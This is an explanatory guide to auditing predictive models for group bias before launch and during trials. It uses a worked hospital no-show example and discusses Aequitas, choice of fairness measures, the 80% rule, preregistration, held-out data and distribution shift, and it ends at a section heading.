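# Bias audits of predictive models before launch and during limited trials

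## What a bias audit measures and when it is run

A bias audit compares how often a predictive model picks out people from different groups, how often it overlooks them and how often it picks them out by mistake. Employers, hospitals and welfare offices use such models to decide who gets an interview or whose claim an inspector looks into. A model can be accurate overall and still make a large share of its mistakes about one group, which a single accuracy figure will not show. An auditor can check for this in stored records before anyone acts on the model's output, or later in a trial that covers only some of the cases.

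A predictive model, in this setting, is a program that uses records of past cases to estimate how likely something is in a new one. It gives each person a score, usually between 0 and 1. The organisation using the model sets a threshold and flags everyone whose score reaches it for some action. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) point out in *Aequitas*, which introduced an open-source audit toolkit of the same name, that public bodies often have the means to act on only a fixed number of people. These bodies rank everyone by score and flag from the top until the staff or the money runs out, so the threshold is the score of the last person flagged.

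### A hospital's missed appointments

To reduce empty slots, a hospital might use a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments and have a clerk phone each flagged patient with a reminder. To audit the model, the hospital would run it on 10,000 past appointments, each with a different patient, where staff already know whether the patient came. Nobody phoned patients because of these scores, so the flags cannot have affected who came.

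Group A has 8,000 of the appointments and 800 no-shows, and group B has 2,000 appointments and 400 no-shows. The groups could be two age bands or the speakers of two languages. The model flags 1,200 patients in group A, 480 of them correctly, and 400 in group B, 180 of them correctly. These counts are enough to fill in a confusion table for each group, which compares the model's predictions with the outcomes.

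| Group A | No-show | Attended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 720 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 320 | 6,480 | 6,800 |
| Total | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |

| Group B | No-show | Attended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 220 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 220 | 1,380 | 1,600 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

Every rate that an audit commonly reports is one number in such a table divided by another.

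| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | flagged ÷ everyone | 1,200 ÷ 8,000 = 15% | 400 ÷ 2,000 = 20% | 1.33 |
| Miss rate | unflagged no-shows ÷ all no-shows | 320 ÷ 800 = 40% | 220 ÷ 400 = 55% | 1.38 |
| False positive rate | flagged attenders ÷ all attenders | 720 ÷ 7,200 = 10% | 220 ÷ 1,600 = 13.75% | 1.38 |
| False discovery rate | flagged attenders ÷ all flagged | 720 ÷ 1,200 = 60% | 220 ÷ 400 = 55% | 0.92 |
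| False omission rate | unflagged no-shows ÷ all unflagged | 320 ÷ 6,800 = 4.7% | 220 ÷ 1,600 = 13.75% | 2.92 |

A "miss" in the miss rate is a no-show that the model failed to flag, not an appointment that a patient missed. Many authors call the miss rate the "false negative rate" and the flag rate the "selection rate". Aequitas calls the flag rate "predicted prevalence" and uses the confusingly similar "predicted positive rate" for the share of all flags that go to one group (75% for A here and 25% for B). Group B's 13.75% appears twice because the model happens to flag 400 people in a group with 400 no-shows, so the two calculations use the same numbers.

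Whether group B is worse off depends on what a flag leads to. Here it leads to a reminder call, which helps the patient. Group B does better on the flag rate, with 20 calls per hundred patients against 15 in group A. It does much worse on the miss rate, since the clerk never phones 55% of the B patients who go on to miss their appointments, against 40% in group A. Both results hold because group B has twice as many no-shows per head but gets only a third more calls.

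Now suppose the hospital uses the flags to double-book slots, so that a patient flagged by mistake arrives and has to wait. It double-books 13.75% of the B patients who attend and 10% of the A patients who attend, so group B is worse off by this measure. But 60% of the double-bookings in group A are mistakes, against 55% in group B, so group A is worse off by that measure. Both calculations use the same wrong flags, 720 in group A and 220 in group B, but the first divides them by the number of patients who attended and the second by the number the model flagged. Saleiro and colleagues advise auditors to look at misses when the action helps people and at wrong flags when it hurts them. This only partly settles which measure to use, because each kind of error still has two rates.

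A disparity is the gap between a group's rate and that of a reference group (here A, the larger), as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. Aequitas uses ratios, and the auditor sets a tolerance, the largest disparity to accept. Under the "80% rule", one setting that Saleiro and colleagues mention, the ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). The hospital's model fails on every rate except the false discovery rate. The result of a ratio test can depend on whether the auditor counts errors or successes. Counting successes replaces the false positive rate with the share of attending patients whom the model correctly does not flag, which is 86.25% in group B and 90% in group A. The ratio is then 0.96, so the model passes on this measure, although its flags are the same.

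### Why the rates cannot all match

Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Every no-show is either a patient the model flagged or one it did not, so for any group:

> no-show rate = flag rate × (1 − false discovery rate) + (1 − flag rate) × false omission rate

For group A this gives 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.047, or 10%. For group B it gives 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.1375, or 20%. The calculation uses only the flag rate, false discovery rate and false omission rate, so two groups with different no-show rates must differ in at least one of the three, whatever model the hospital buys.

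Saleiro and colleagues credit Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova with a more troublesome version of this result. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. When a score is calibrated and the groups' true rates of the outcome differ, the groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal miss rates.

A similar conflict appears at a single threshold. Suppose the hospital's developers rebuild the model so that group B gets group A's miss rate, 40%, and A's false discovery rate, 60%. The model must then catch 240 of B's 400 no-shows, and those 240 must be 40% of B's flags. So it flags 600 patients, 360 of them wrongly, and group B's false positive rate rises to 22.5%, more than double group A's. Suppose the developers match the miss rate and the false positive rate instead. The model catches the same 240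 and wrongly flags 160. B's false discovery rate drops to 40% while A's stays at 60%, so a flag is much less reliable for group A. A model that never flagged anyone wrongly would avoid this conflict, but if it missed 40% of the no-shows in each group, it would still flag 6% of group A and 12% of group B.

None of this depends on why group B misses more appointments. The cause could be longer bus journeys or a receptionist who logs B's late arrivals as no-shows, though in the second case the records are wrong, and so is every rate calculated from them.

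One of Saleiro and colleagues' published audits has the same structure as the hospital's. A large American city wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend within six months, out of about 400,000 with repeated contact with the criminal justice system. Black people were about twice as likely as white people to be among the 150 (0.055% against 0.028%). They also had a higher false omission rate (5.6% against 3.5%), which the paper counts as a bias against them.

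The identity above suggests a different reading of that second finding. When a model flags only 150 of 400,000 people, a group's false omission rate is almost the same as its true rate of reoffending. By the paper's figures, the data included roughly 90,000 Black people, so no choice of 150 names could have moved the 5.6% by more than about 0.2 of a percentage point. The gap reflects a real difference in the groups' recorded reoffending and gives an auditor almost no information about the model. Saleiro and colleagues also report that the city's existing method was more biased on the same measure. They omit the figures for lack of space, but by this arithmetic the difference can only have been tiny.

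### Before selection, before launch and during a trial

Saleiro and colleagues list three times to run an audit: before developers select a model, before an organisation puts the selected model into operation, and during a limited trial.

Developers usually build many candidate models and keep one. Auditing every candidate before selection lets the team weigh disparities together with accuracy while it can still choose a different model. Saleiro and colleagues assign this audit to the data scientists building the system, because only they have the candidates. Their own case studies do not quite follow this process. For the reoffending project, the team built several hundred models, chose the one that was most often right about its top 150 (73% of the time), and then audited that one. In another project, which predicted which HIV patients would drop out of care, they again selected models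 for precision, the share of flags that are right, and published the audit of the best performer. If either audit had found an intolerable disparity, the team would have had to reconsider its choice.

The organisation that will rely on the model, which Saleiro and colleagues describe as the policymaker or client, is responsible for the audit before launch. The audit uses held-out data, records that the developers did not use to build the model, because a model tends to perform better on cases it has already learned from. In the example, the hospital would run the audit itself, or hire someone to do it, before signing off on the vendor's product. It would not need access to the model. *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023), a German-language text on fairness in AI, recommends the tool Aequitas to outside auditors because it needs only a test set of outcomes and predictions. Saleiro and colleagues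 want the client to repeat the audit periodically after launch, because a model's fairness can degrade over time.

Before launch, a client can also compare the model with whatever it would replace. The HIV clinic had been using rules that imitated a clinician's judgement. Under those rules the false omission rate was 10.7% for white patients and 7.7% for Black patients; under the model it was 8.6% and 7.2%, so both the difference and the ratio between the groups shrank. The result for men and women is less clear. The rate fell from 10% to 8.9% for men and from 6.4% to 5.7% for women. The difference shrank from 3.6 percentage points to 3.2, but the ratio, which is the measure Aequitas reports, stayed at 1.56.

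Saleiro and colleagues conclude from these projects that the models had biases and that the practices they would replace were, in most cases, much more biased. It is reasonable to check for this, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from three projects that used their own models, one of them without the comparison.

In a limited trial, the model is used on some of the live cases. In an A/B test, chance decides which cases go to the new model and which to the present practice. The original description, in *Aequitas*, is narrower than the usual retelling. It covers the trial of a revised algorithm, which the auditor judges against the biases the same system showed in earlier use. In *The Right Tool for the Job* (2022), a review of open-source audit tools, the auditor finds bias during the limited trial, and the developers then revise the algorithm accordingly. Under the original description,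 the hospital could not run a trial audit of its first model, because it has no earlier version in use to compare it with. Under the later one, the first launch can itself be the trial, with some patients getting calls on the model's advice and the rest getting whatever reminders the hospital sends now.

Saleiro and colleagues do not specify who should run the trial audit. The hospital is the obvious candidate because it controls who gets a call and sees who turns up, but the developers will need the results to make any revisions. A trial also does not guarantee an audit. The third project in the paper, a system to warn a police department about officers at risk of a harmful encounter with the public, ran as a pilot in 2016 to check its predictions and went live in November 2017, and the audit in the paper is of the deployed model.

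### Where the law requires or rewards an audit

Few laws explicitly require a bias audit. One is New York City's, which since July 2023 has required employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems to examine their training and test data for possible biases. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment now in force postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under existing EU product legislation. The amendment also allows, but does not require, more organisations to process sensitive personal data to detect bias.

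Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops both. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists notices to consumers, three years of record-keeping and a right to human review after an adverse decision. Those duties start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the company x.AI might delay them.

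Elsewhere in the United States, the law mostly gives employers a reason to test for bias but does not require it. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally, and an employer can hardly know the effect without measuring it. The law also requires notice to workers, but the state postponed the detailed notice rules in June, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). California's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, go further by making evidence of anti-bias testing, "or the lack of evidence", relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, along with the quality, recency and scope of the testing (quoted in Data Protection Report, 2025).

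California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions, which begin on 1 January 2027, require businesses to offer people an opt-out or a human appeal. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes an exception for tools that only assess ability for hiring or admission and do so without unlawful discrimination. A business that relies on the exception would presumably want test results to support its claim. A Connecticut law will let courts consider anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, and its rules for automated hiring tools take effect on 1 October 2027.

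## What to settle before looking at any results

Group B's rates in the hospital's table range from 0.92 to 2.92 times group A's, so an auditor who chooses a rate after seeing those ratios is also choosing the audit's result. The hospital therefore has to decide beforehand what a flag leads to, which groups to compare, which rate counts, how large a gap to accept and what present practice to compare the model with. These are mostly decisions about the hospital's aims, and the developers cannot make them alone. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, who helped create Aequitas, recommends that data scientists, decision-makers and the people whom the model will affect discuss them together.

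### The action, the groups and the reference group

The plan has to name a specific action. "Contact the patient" is too vague, because the same 1,600 flags help patients if a clerk phones them and can harm them if the hospital double-books their slots. If the hospital later changes the action, it needs a new audit. Some actions both help and harm. In the police project, a flag could lead to training or counselling for an officer, so Saleiro and colleagues looked at both wrong flags and misses. The hospital can treat a reminder call as help, because a wasted call takes a clerk a minute or two, while a missed no-show leaves a slot empty and a patient untreated.

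The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) advises the city's developers to start with experts who know the population when choosing the groups. It also suggests plotting a model's errors against features such as household income to see where they cluster. The hospital should make such plots from the developers' records and keep the held-out data for the audit.

Some gaps appear only when the auditor combines characteristics. Rodolfa and colleagues describe a 2018 test by Buolamwini and Gebru of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's system was wrong 20.3% of the time when it labelled someone female and 5.6% of the time when it labelled someone male. When the results were also split by skin tone, the error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned people labelled female and 0.3% for lighter-skinned people labelled male. Each extra split leaves fewer records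 per group, so the plan should name a few combinations that someone has a reason to worry about.

Saleiro and colleagues give three ways to pick the reference group: the largest group, the group with the lowest value of the rate being compared, or a historically favoured group. The choice hardly matters with only two groups, since swapping them turns a ratio of 1.375 into 0.73, and both are outside the 80% rule's band. With three groups, it can decide the result. If the hospital also had a group C with a miss rate of 48%, between A's 40% and B's 55%, then using C as the reference would give A a ratio of 0.83 and B a ratio of 1.15, and both would pass. Group B would fail if A were the reference. For an error rate, the strictest option is to compare every group with the one that has the lowest rate.

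### The fairness tree

The "fairness tree" is a chart of questions that leads to a measure. Saleiro and colleagues designed it with policymakers after early users complained that Aequitas produced many measures but no guidance on which to use. The City of Amsterdam reproduces the chart in full.

1. *Does fairness here concern who gets flagged, or who suffers errors?* An auditor concerned with who gets flagged compares either equal numbers from each group or equal flag rates. Rodolfa and colleagues put job and housing advertisements here, because American law on them concerns who sees the advertisement. The hospital cares about patients whom the clerk should have phoned, so it chooses errors.
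2. *Are the recorded outcomes trustworthy?* If not, the tree leads to "counterfactual fairness", which means working out whether the prediction would change if the person belonged to another group. This needs an agreed diagram of what causes what, and the City of Amsterdam admits that people rarely agree on one. The hospital can answer yes if it has checked that receptionists do not log late arrivals as no-shows.
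3. *Does the action harm or help?* A harmful action directs the auditor to wrong flags, and a helpful one to misses.
4. *For a helpful action, can the organisation reach most people in need, or only a small fraction?* If only a small fraction, the measure is the share of people in need whom the model catches, also called recall.
5. *Otherwise, whose chances should be equal?* The table gives the options, with the hospital's ratio of B to A for each.

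| Whose chances the auditor compares | If a flag harms | If a flag helps |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | Wrong flags ÷ group size (1.22) | Misses ÷ group size (2.75) |
| Those the model flagged, or left out | False discovery rate (0.92) | False omission rate (2.92) |
| Those who did not need a flag, or did | False positive rate (1.375) | Miss rate (1.375) |

The hospital's clerk can make 1,600 calls and there were 1,200 no-shows, so with a perfect model the clerk could call every one of those patients. That puts the hospital in the right-hand column, where the choice is between the miss rate and the false omission rate. Limited capacity is a reason to prefer the miss rate, because when a programme reaches few people, the false omission rate mostly reflects each group's true level of need. The reoffending project showed this, and Rodolfa and colleagues also make the point.

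When a hospital can make few calls, a model can fail the 80% rule on false omission rates even if every call goes to the group with the higher rate. Suppose the clerk can make only 160 calls, and the model assigns all of them to group B patients who would have missed their appointments. Group B's false omission rate is still 13.0%, compared with 10% in group A, which got no calls. The ratio is 1.30, which fails the 80% rule.

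The miss rate can also hide a gap between groups at that scale. If the 160 calls went to 120 patients in group A and 40 in group B, and 60% of the calls in each group were right, the model would miss 91% of A's no-shows and 94% of B's. The ratio of B's miss rate to A's is 1.03, which looks almost equal. The model would catch 9% of A's no-shows and 6% of B's, a ratio of 0.67, which shows more accurately who gets help.

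By contrast, Saleiro and colleagues rejected the miss rate in the reoffending project as inappropriate for so few places and used the false omission rate. But a later chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, who all worked on the Aequitas paper, recommends the share caught for this situation, and the arithmetic supports that advice. The hospital should therefore make the share caught its main measure. It is one minus the miss rate, so it carries the same information, and it still works if the budget shrinks. It is currently 60% in group A and 45% in group B, a ratio of 0.75.

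An organisation may want to do more than equalise the share caught in each group. Where groups differ in need because of past injustice, Rodolfa and colleagues have sometimes aimed to make each group's share proportional to its need. Group B has twice group A's no-show rate, so its share caught would have to be twice A's, which is impossible while A's is 60%.

The City of Amsterdam's handbook includes equalised odds, which requires equal false positive and true positive rates across groups, but gives the formula for precision instead. Anyone using the handbook should check its formulas.

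### The 80% rule and its band

The 80% rule comes from American employment law, specifically the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978 (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). An auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a result below 80% is a warning sign. The City of Amsterdam equates such a result with discrimination, which is too strong. Under the guidelines, an employer whose procedure had an adverse impact had to show through a formal study that the procedure was job-related, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

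The rule's legal standing has weakened this year. In June the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. On 31 July the government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review in July, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Employers would still face liability for policies that disproportionately affect a protected group, according to the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026).

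Aequitas applies the 0.8 threshold to every rate, where the original rule covered only selection, and its band of 0.8 to 1.25 adds an upper limit. Users should check which formula they are using, because Saleiro and colleagues write the tolerance as 0.8, while *Understanding Output*, a page of the Aequitas documentation, uses the same symbol for 20%. A user who put 0.8 into the documentation's formula would accept any ratio from 0.2 to 5.

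The hospital's model passes on the false discovery rate (0.92) and fails on the miss rate (1.375) and the flag rate (1.33). Group B is worse off on the miss rate, but on the flag rate, group A's 15% is only 75% of group B's 20%, so under the original rule group A receives too few calls. The auditor has to work out which group each gap hurts, because a two-sided band only detects that a gap exists.

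The band is also stricter on some versions of a measure than on others. If group A's results stayed the same, the model would have to catch 12 more of B's no-shows to raise the ratio of shares caught to 0.8, but 20 more to lower the ratio of miss rates to 1.25. There is no particular reason to use 0.8 or 1.25 for reminder calls, and the City of Amsterdam recommends setting a tolerance for each use.

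Ratios are hardest to interpret when the rates are tiny. In the reoffending project, the model flagged Black people at about twice the rate of white people, a difference of only 27 people in 100,000. About 15 of the 150 people on the list were white. If five more places had gone to white people instead of Hispanic people, the ratio would have dropped to about 1.5. A ratio is still useful for seeing how a programme shares out scarce places, but the plan should also set a tolerance for the difference. The hospital, for example, might accept a difference of no more than 10 percentage points between the shares caught in each group.

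### The present practice as a baseline

Rodolfa and colleagues point out that an auditor can calculate these rates for any set of decisions with known outcomes, whether they came from a judge, a caseworker or a rule of thumb. If the clerk now phones everyone who missed their last appointment, the hospital should work out which of the same 10,000 appointments that rule would have picked, and compare the rule's rates with the model's at the same number of calls.

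The comparison must cover the rates as well as the ratios. If the hospital makes no reminder calls today, it misses every no-show in both groups, and the ratio is 1. Phoning 1,600 patients at random also gives a ratio of about 1, and would catch about 128 no-shows in group A and 64 in group B. The model catches 480 and 180. Its results are less equal than either alternative's but better for both groups, and the hospital should decide in advance how to weigh the benefit against the inequality.

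### Choosing the measure afterwards

The result of a bias audit can depend on the measure, as it did for COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The figures here are from Rodolfa and colleagues. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that among defendants rated high risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 1.96 on ProPublica's measure and 0.90 on Northpointe's, so COMPAS falls outside the band on the first and within it on the second. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) call this arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, though they concede that they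 cannot say either side did it on purpose.

One paper defines fairness hacking as searching through groups or measures and reporting only the convenient ones. It describes a model trained on a US health survey to predict use of medical care, and compares the results for Black and white people on 12 measures. Four pointed to a bias against white people and eight to a bias against Black people. Some of the measures overlap, so the count alone doesn't settle which group the model was biased against, but someone arguing for either view could have reported only the measures that supported it.

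Testing more groups can also hide a gap. When race was tested alone, the gap in the share of people the model caught was 12.1 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 23.8 points. After a standard correction for testing all 134 yes-or-no characteristics in the survey, the range included zero. An auditor could therefore deliberately hide a gap by testing many characteristics that nobody had asked about.

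Choosing the measure in advance does not solve the problem by itself. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) used a single measure, the largest gap between racial groups in either the false positive rate or the share caught, from 0 (equal) to 1. Using census data, they built 61,440 models that predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. They then evaluated each model in 28 ways, without changing the models or their predictions. They varied whether to compare all racial groups separately or white people with everyone else, whether to leave out certain small groups, and which of seven sets of records to use, such as Los Angeles only or citizens only.

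For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest results were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.80% they covered the whole range from 0 to 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. Tiny groups probably explain much of this spread, since a group of two or three people can easily have a rate of 0% or 100%. A hospital with two large groups should expect smaller swings. The plan still has to fix the groups, exclusions and records along with the measure. Related work includes "D-hacking", a 2024 paper by Black, Gillis and Hall that *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) cites.

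### A written plan, dated before the test

Meding and Hagendorff borrow their main remedy from psychology and medicine, where researchers register a study's methods before collecting data. An auditor would write down the groups and the measure, with reasons, before running the analysis. Simson and colleagues propose a complementary remedy called multiverse analysis, in which the auditor runs every defensible version of the evaluation and publishes all the results. The hospital can do both. Its plan would name the version that decides the audit's outcome, and the full set of results would show how fragile that outcome is.

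Rodolfa and colleagues doubt that people can agree on a measure in the abstract, and suggest looking at preliminary results together. That helps discussion but is risky in an audit. The City of Amsterdam's approach avoids the risk by showing people simulated results, such as invented confusion tables, and asking which they would find unfair. Its handbook is inconsistent about when stakeholders should set tolerances. One passage has them do so after seeing the analysis, while the step-by-step plan has them do so before, which is better.

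A fixed plan will sometimes omit the group that fares worst. In the HIV project, Saleiro and colleagues noticed a relatively high miss rate among patients aged 18 to 25, a high-risk group in that city. Such a finding should be reported even if nobody listed the age band beforehand. Meding and Hagendorff would have auditors label it as exploratory, so that readers know it came out of a search. The hospital could then test it on the next month's appointments. An unplanned sign of harm is reason enough to delay a launch while that test runs, but a favorable result on an unplanned measure should not overturn a failure on the planned one, because with this many rates to choose from, one will usually pass.

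The whole plan fits on a page. The hospital's, if it had written one before seeing its tables, might have looked like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and signatures | Hospital and vendor sign before the auditor receives any outcomes |
| Model | Version number, and the threshold that gives 1,600 flags |
| Action | A reminder call, which helps the patient; any other use needs a new plan |
| Records | 10,000 past appointments, one per patient, with every exclusion listed |
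| Groups | A and B, and each of them split by sex |
| Reference group | A, the largest; for the split groups, the largest of the four |
| Main measure | Share of no-shows caught, because the clerk's time is limited |
| Tolerance | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, and a gap of at most 10 percentage points |
| Baseline | The present reminder practice and 1,600 random calls, on the same records |
| Also published | All the other rates, and the main measure under other reasonable groupings |
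| Unplanned findings | Reported as exploratory and tested on the next month's appointments |
| If the model fails | The hospital's named decision-maker delays the launch and sends the model back to the vendor |

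## Assembling the records, scores and outcomes

The hospital's plan calls for 10,000 past appointments, and somebody now has to turn them into a table with one row for each. A row needs the model's flag, what the patient did, and the patient's group. Aequitas' *Understanding Input Data* gives a format simple enough to carry over to other tools, with a `score` column, a `label_value` column for the outcome and one column for each characteristic that the auditor wants to compare. The hospital's first rows might look like this:

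| entity_id | score | label_value | group | sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A | F |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | B | M |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | A | M |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | B | F |

A 1 under `label_value` means the patient missed the appointment. The model correctly flagged patient 1, failed to flag patient 2 and wrongly flagged patient 3.

The web version of Aequitas accepts only 0 or 1 as a score, so the hospital has to apply its threshold first. The command-line version also accepts raw scores if the user sets a threshold, and a `model_id` column lets a developer audit many candidate models in one run. Aequitas splits numeric columns such as age into quartiles, four groups of equal size, which are rarely the groups specified in a plan. In the HIV project the high miss rate was among patients aged 18 to 25, and a bottom quartile running from 18 to 37 could have hidden it, so the hospital should make its own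 age bands. It should also check the column names, because Saleiro and colleagues call the outcome column `label` in version 1.0.0 of the package.

With only flags and groups, the hospital can calculate each group's flag rate and its share of all flags, even for appointments that have not yet taken place. It needs outcomes to calculate the miss rate, false positive rate, false discovery rate and false omission rate. For these error rates, Aequitas requires an outcome for everyone the organisation considered, including the people it did not act on. Many organisations cannot supply all of these outcomes.

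### Records the model has already seen

The Aequitas documentation also requires rows scored after the model was built, at least when the audit will help developers choose a model. Held-out data serve the same purpose before launch. A model that had memorised its training records would make no mistakes on them for either group, so there would be no gap in error rates to find.

Even partial overlap with the training data can change the audit's result. Suppose the vendor used 5,000 of the hospital's 10,000 appointments, half of each group's, to build the model. On those records, the model catches 90% of the no-shows in both groups. On the rest, it catches 60% in group A and 45% in group B, as before. The auditor sees only the combined rates, 75% for group A and 67.5% for group B. The ratio is 0.90 and the gap is 7.5 percentage points, so the model passes both of the hospital's tolerances. On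 the fresh records alone, the ratio is 0.75 and the gap is 15 points, so it fails both.

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on COMPAS records and found a larger disparity between men and women on new records than on the training records, most noticeably when the networks had few records to learn from. Three techniques meant to reduce disparity did not reliably narrow this gap. Some narrowed it slightly, and others widened it, in certain cases to double the gap under ordinary training.

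Developers often know the group membership of only a few people in their data. *FRAPPE* (2023) tested a standard fairness technique on a census income dataset, keeping group membership for only 0.1% of the training records. The gap in false positive rates between groups quickly fell to almost nothing on the training data but kept growing on the test data. With plentiful group data, the technique kept the gap low on both. A vendor's report that it has removed a disparity is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats the measurement on records the vendor never had.

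The simplest protection is to split the records by date, so that the developers get the older ones and the auditor the newer ones. The split needs a gap as long as the outcome takes to appear. Suppose a model that predicts whether someone will reoffend within six months is meant to be ready at the start of January 2026. The training cases have to stop at the end of June 2025, because the six-month outcomes of later cases will not yet be known. A developer who builds the model later, from a complete database, can include cases from October 2025 without noticing the problem, even though some of their outcomes date from the spring of 2026, the period that the auditor means to test.

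The delay also affects the most recent cases. Outcomes for cases from January to March 2026 will not be complete until the end of September. An auditor who pulls the data in July will enter a 0 for everyone who was going to reoffend in August. If courts report more slowly in the district where one group lives, that group will get more of these false zeros.

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed models that predict complications within 30 days of surgery. They left out operations from the last three months of their data so that outcomes had time to appear, and used only information that staff had collected before each operation. The hospital also needs to use only information recorded before each appointment, because a "rebooked" field, which staff fill in after a missed appointment, would reveal the outcome. The gap at the end of its data can be short,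 because the clerk phones two days ahead and the outcome is known on the day.

### Another place, another year, another mix

Fresh records can still come from people unlike those the model will score. If the 10,000 appointments are all from the main site, the audit is weak evidence about bias at a clinic across town.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) tested the same model for skin conditions on patients like those in its training data and on a second population. The paper measured how often the correct condition was among the model's top three predictions.

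| Patients | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.52% | 79.35% |
| Women | 88.95% | 79.02% |
| Men | 87.78% | 79.85% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 88.51% | 81.85% |

The gap between women and men changed direction, but it is only about one point, no bigger than the differences between retrained copies of the model. The age result is clearer. Young adults matched the overall figure almost exactly in the first population but were 2.5 points above it in the second, so an audit on the first would have found nothing to report about them.

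Tests on American census data support this. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, trained models on data from one state to predict who earns more than $50,000 and tested them in the other 49. The racial gap in flag rates could grow or shrink, and a model adjusted to have equal flag rates in its home state could have unequal rates elsewhere. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reports a similar experiment with models from California. Two standard methods of equalising error rates both left a larger gap than permitted in each of 11 other states, whose populations were 68% to 95% white. The excess varied with the state's racial make-up.

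A small gap in a new place can also be misleading. Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, found that a model trained in Puerto Rico had a small racial gap in miss rates when they applied it to the states. Only about one worker in eight in Puerto Rico earned over $50,000, and the model appeared fair because it overlooked high earners.

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's group gaps change over time. Ding and colleagues followed a national income model from 2014 to 2018 and found that its accuracy slipped slightly while the racial gap in flag rates hardly changed. Davis and colleagues followed their surgical models for ten years, over 1.57 million operations, and found larger changes. At the start, accuracy was higher for women than for men by 12.5 points in the model for deaths, 9.6 points in the one for readmissions and 9.0 points in the one for pneumonia.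 All three gaps widened. In the pneumonia model, accuracy for Black patients began 1.3 points above that for white patients but fell faster. The gap still grew, so white patients presumably ended with the higher accuracy. Four years of data on one income task are weak support for relying on old records, so the hospital should use its most recent complete months.

A column for the site also helps. In a lung-cancer study, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, one model caught 96% of the relevant patients at one centre and 63% at another, with no significant difference between the sexes. If most of a hospital's group B patients attended the site where the model did worse, the audit would show the difference between sites as a difference between groups, and the remedy might be to fix the site's equipment or record-keeping.

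A test set can also misrepresent the target population because somebody designed it that way. When an outcome is rare, developers often add extra positive cases so that they have enough to study. Suppose the vendor sends the hospital a test set in which half of each group's rows are no-shows. The flag rate in any group is:

> flag rate = no-show rate × share caught + (1 − no-show rate) × false positive rate

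*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) uses this identity to show which measures stay the same after such a change. If the model scores the extra no-shows the same way as the ordinary ones in their group, the miss rate and the false positive rate don't change, but the other rates do.

| Rate | Real mix: A, B | B ÷ A | Half no-shows: A, B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
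| Miss rate | 40%, 55% | 1.38 | 40%, 55% | 1.38 |
| False positive rate | 10%, 13.75% | 1.38 | 10%, 13.75% | 1.38 |
| Flag rate | 15%, 20% | 1.33 | 35%, 29.4% | 0.84 |
| False discovery rate | 60%, 55% | 0.92 | 14.3%, 23.4% | 1.64 |
| False omission rate | 4.7%, 13.75% | 2.92 | 30.8%, 38.9% | 1.27 |

Group B gets more calls than group A and a smaller share of them are wasted, but the enriched set shows the reverse. The hospital can correct both figures by putting the real no-show rates, 10% and 20%, back into the formula. This works if the vendor drew the extra no-shows at random from each group's no-shows. If the vendor instead picked patients who miss every appointment, the miss rate is wrong too, because those patients are easy to spot.

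### Outcomes that nobody saw

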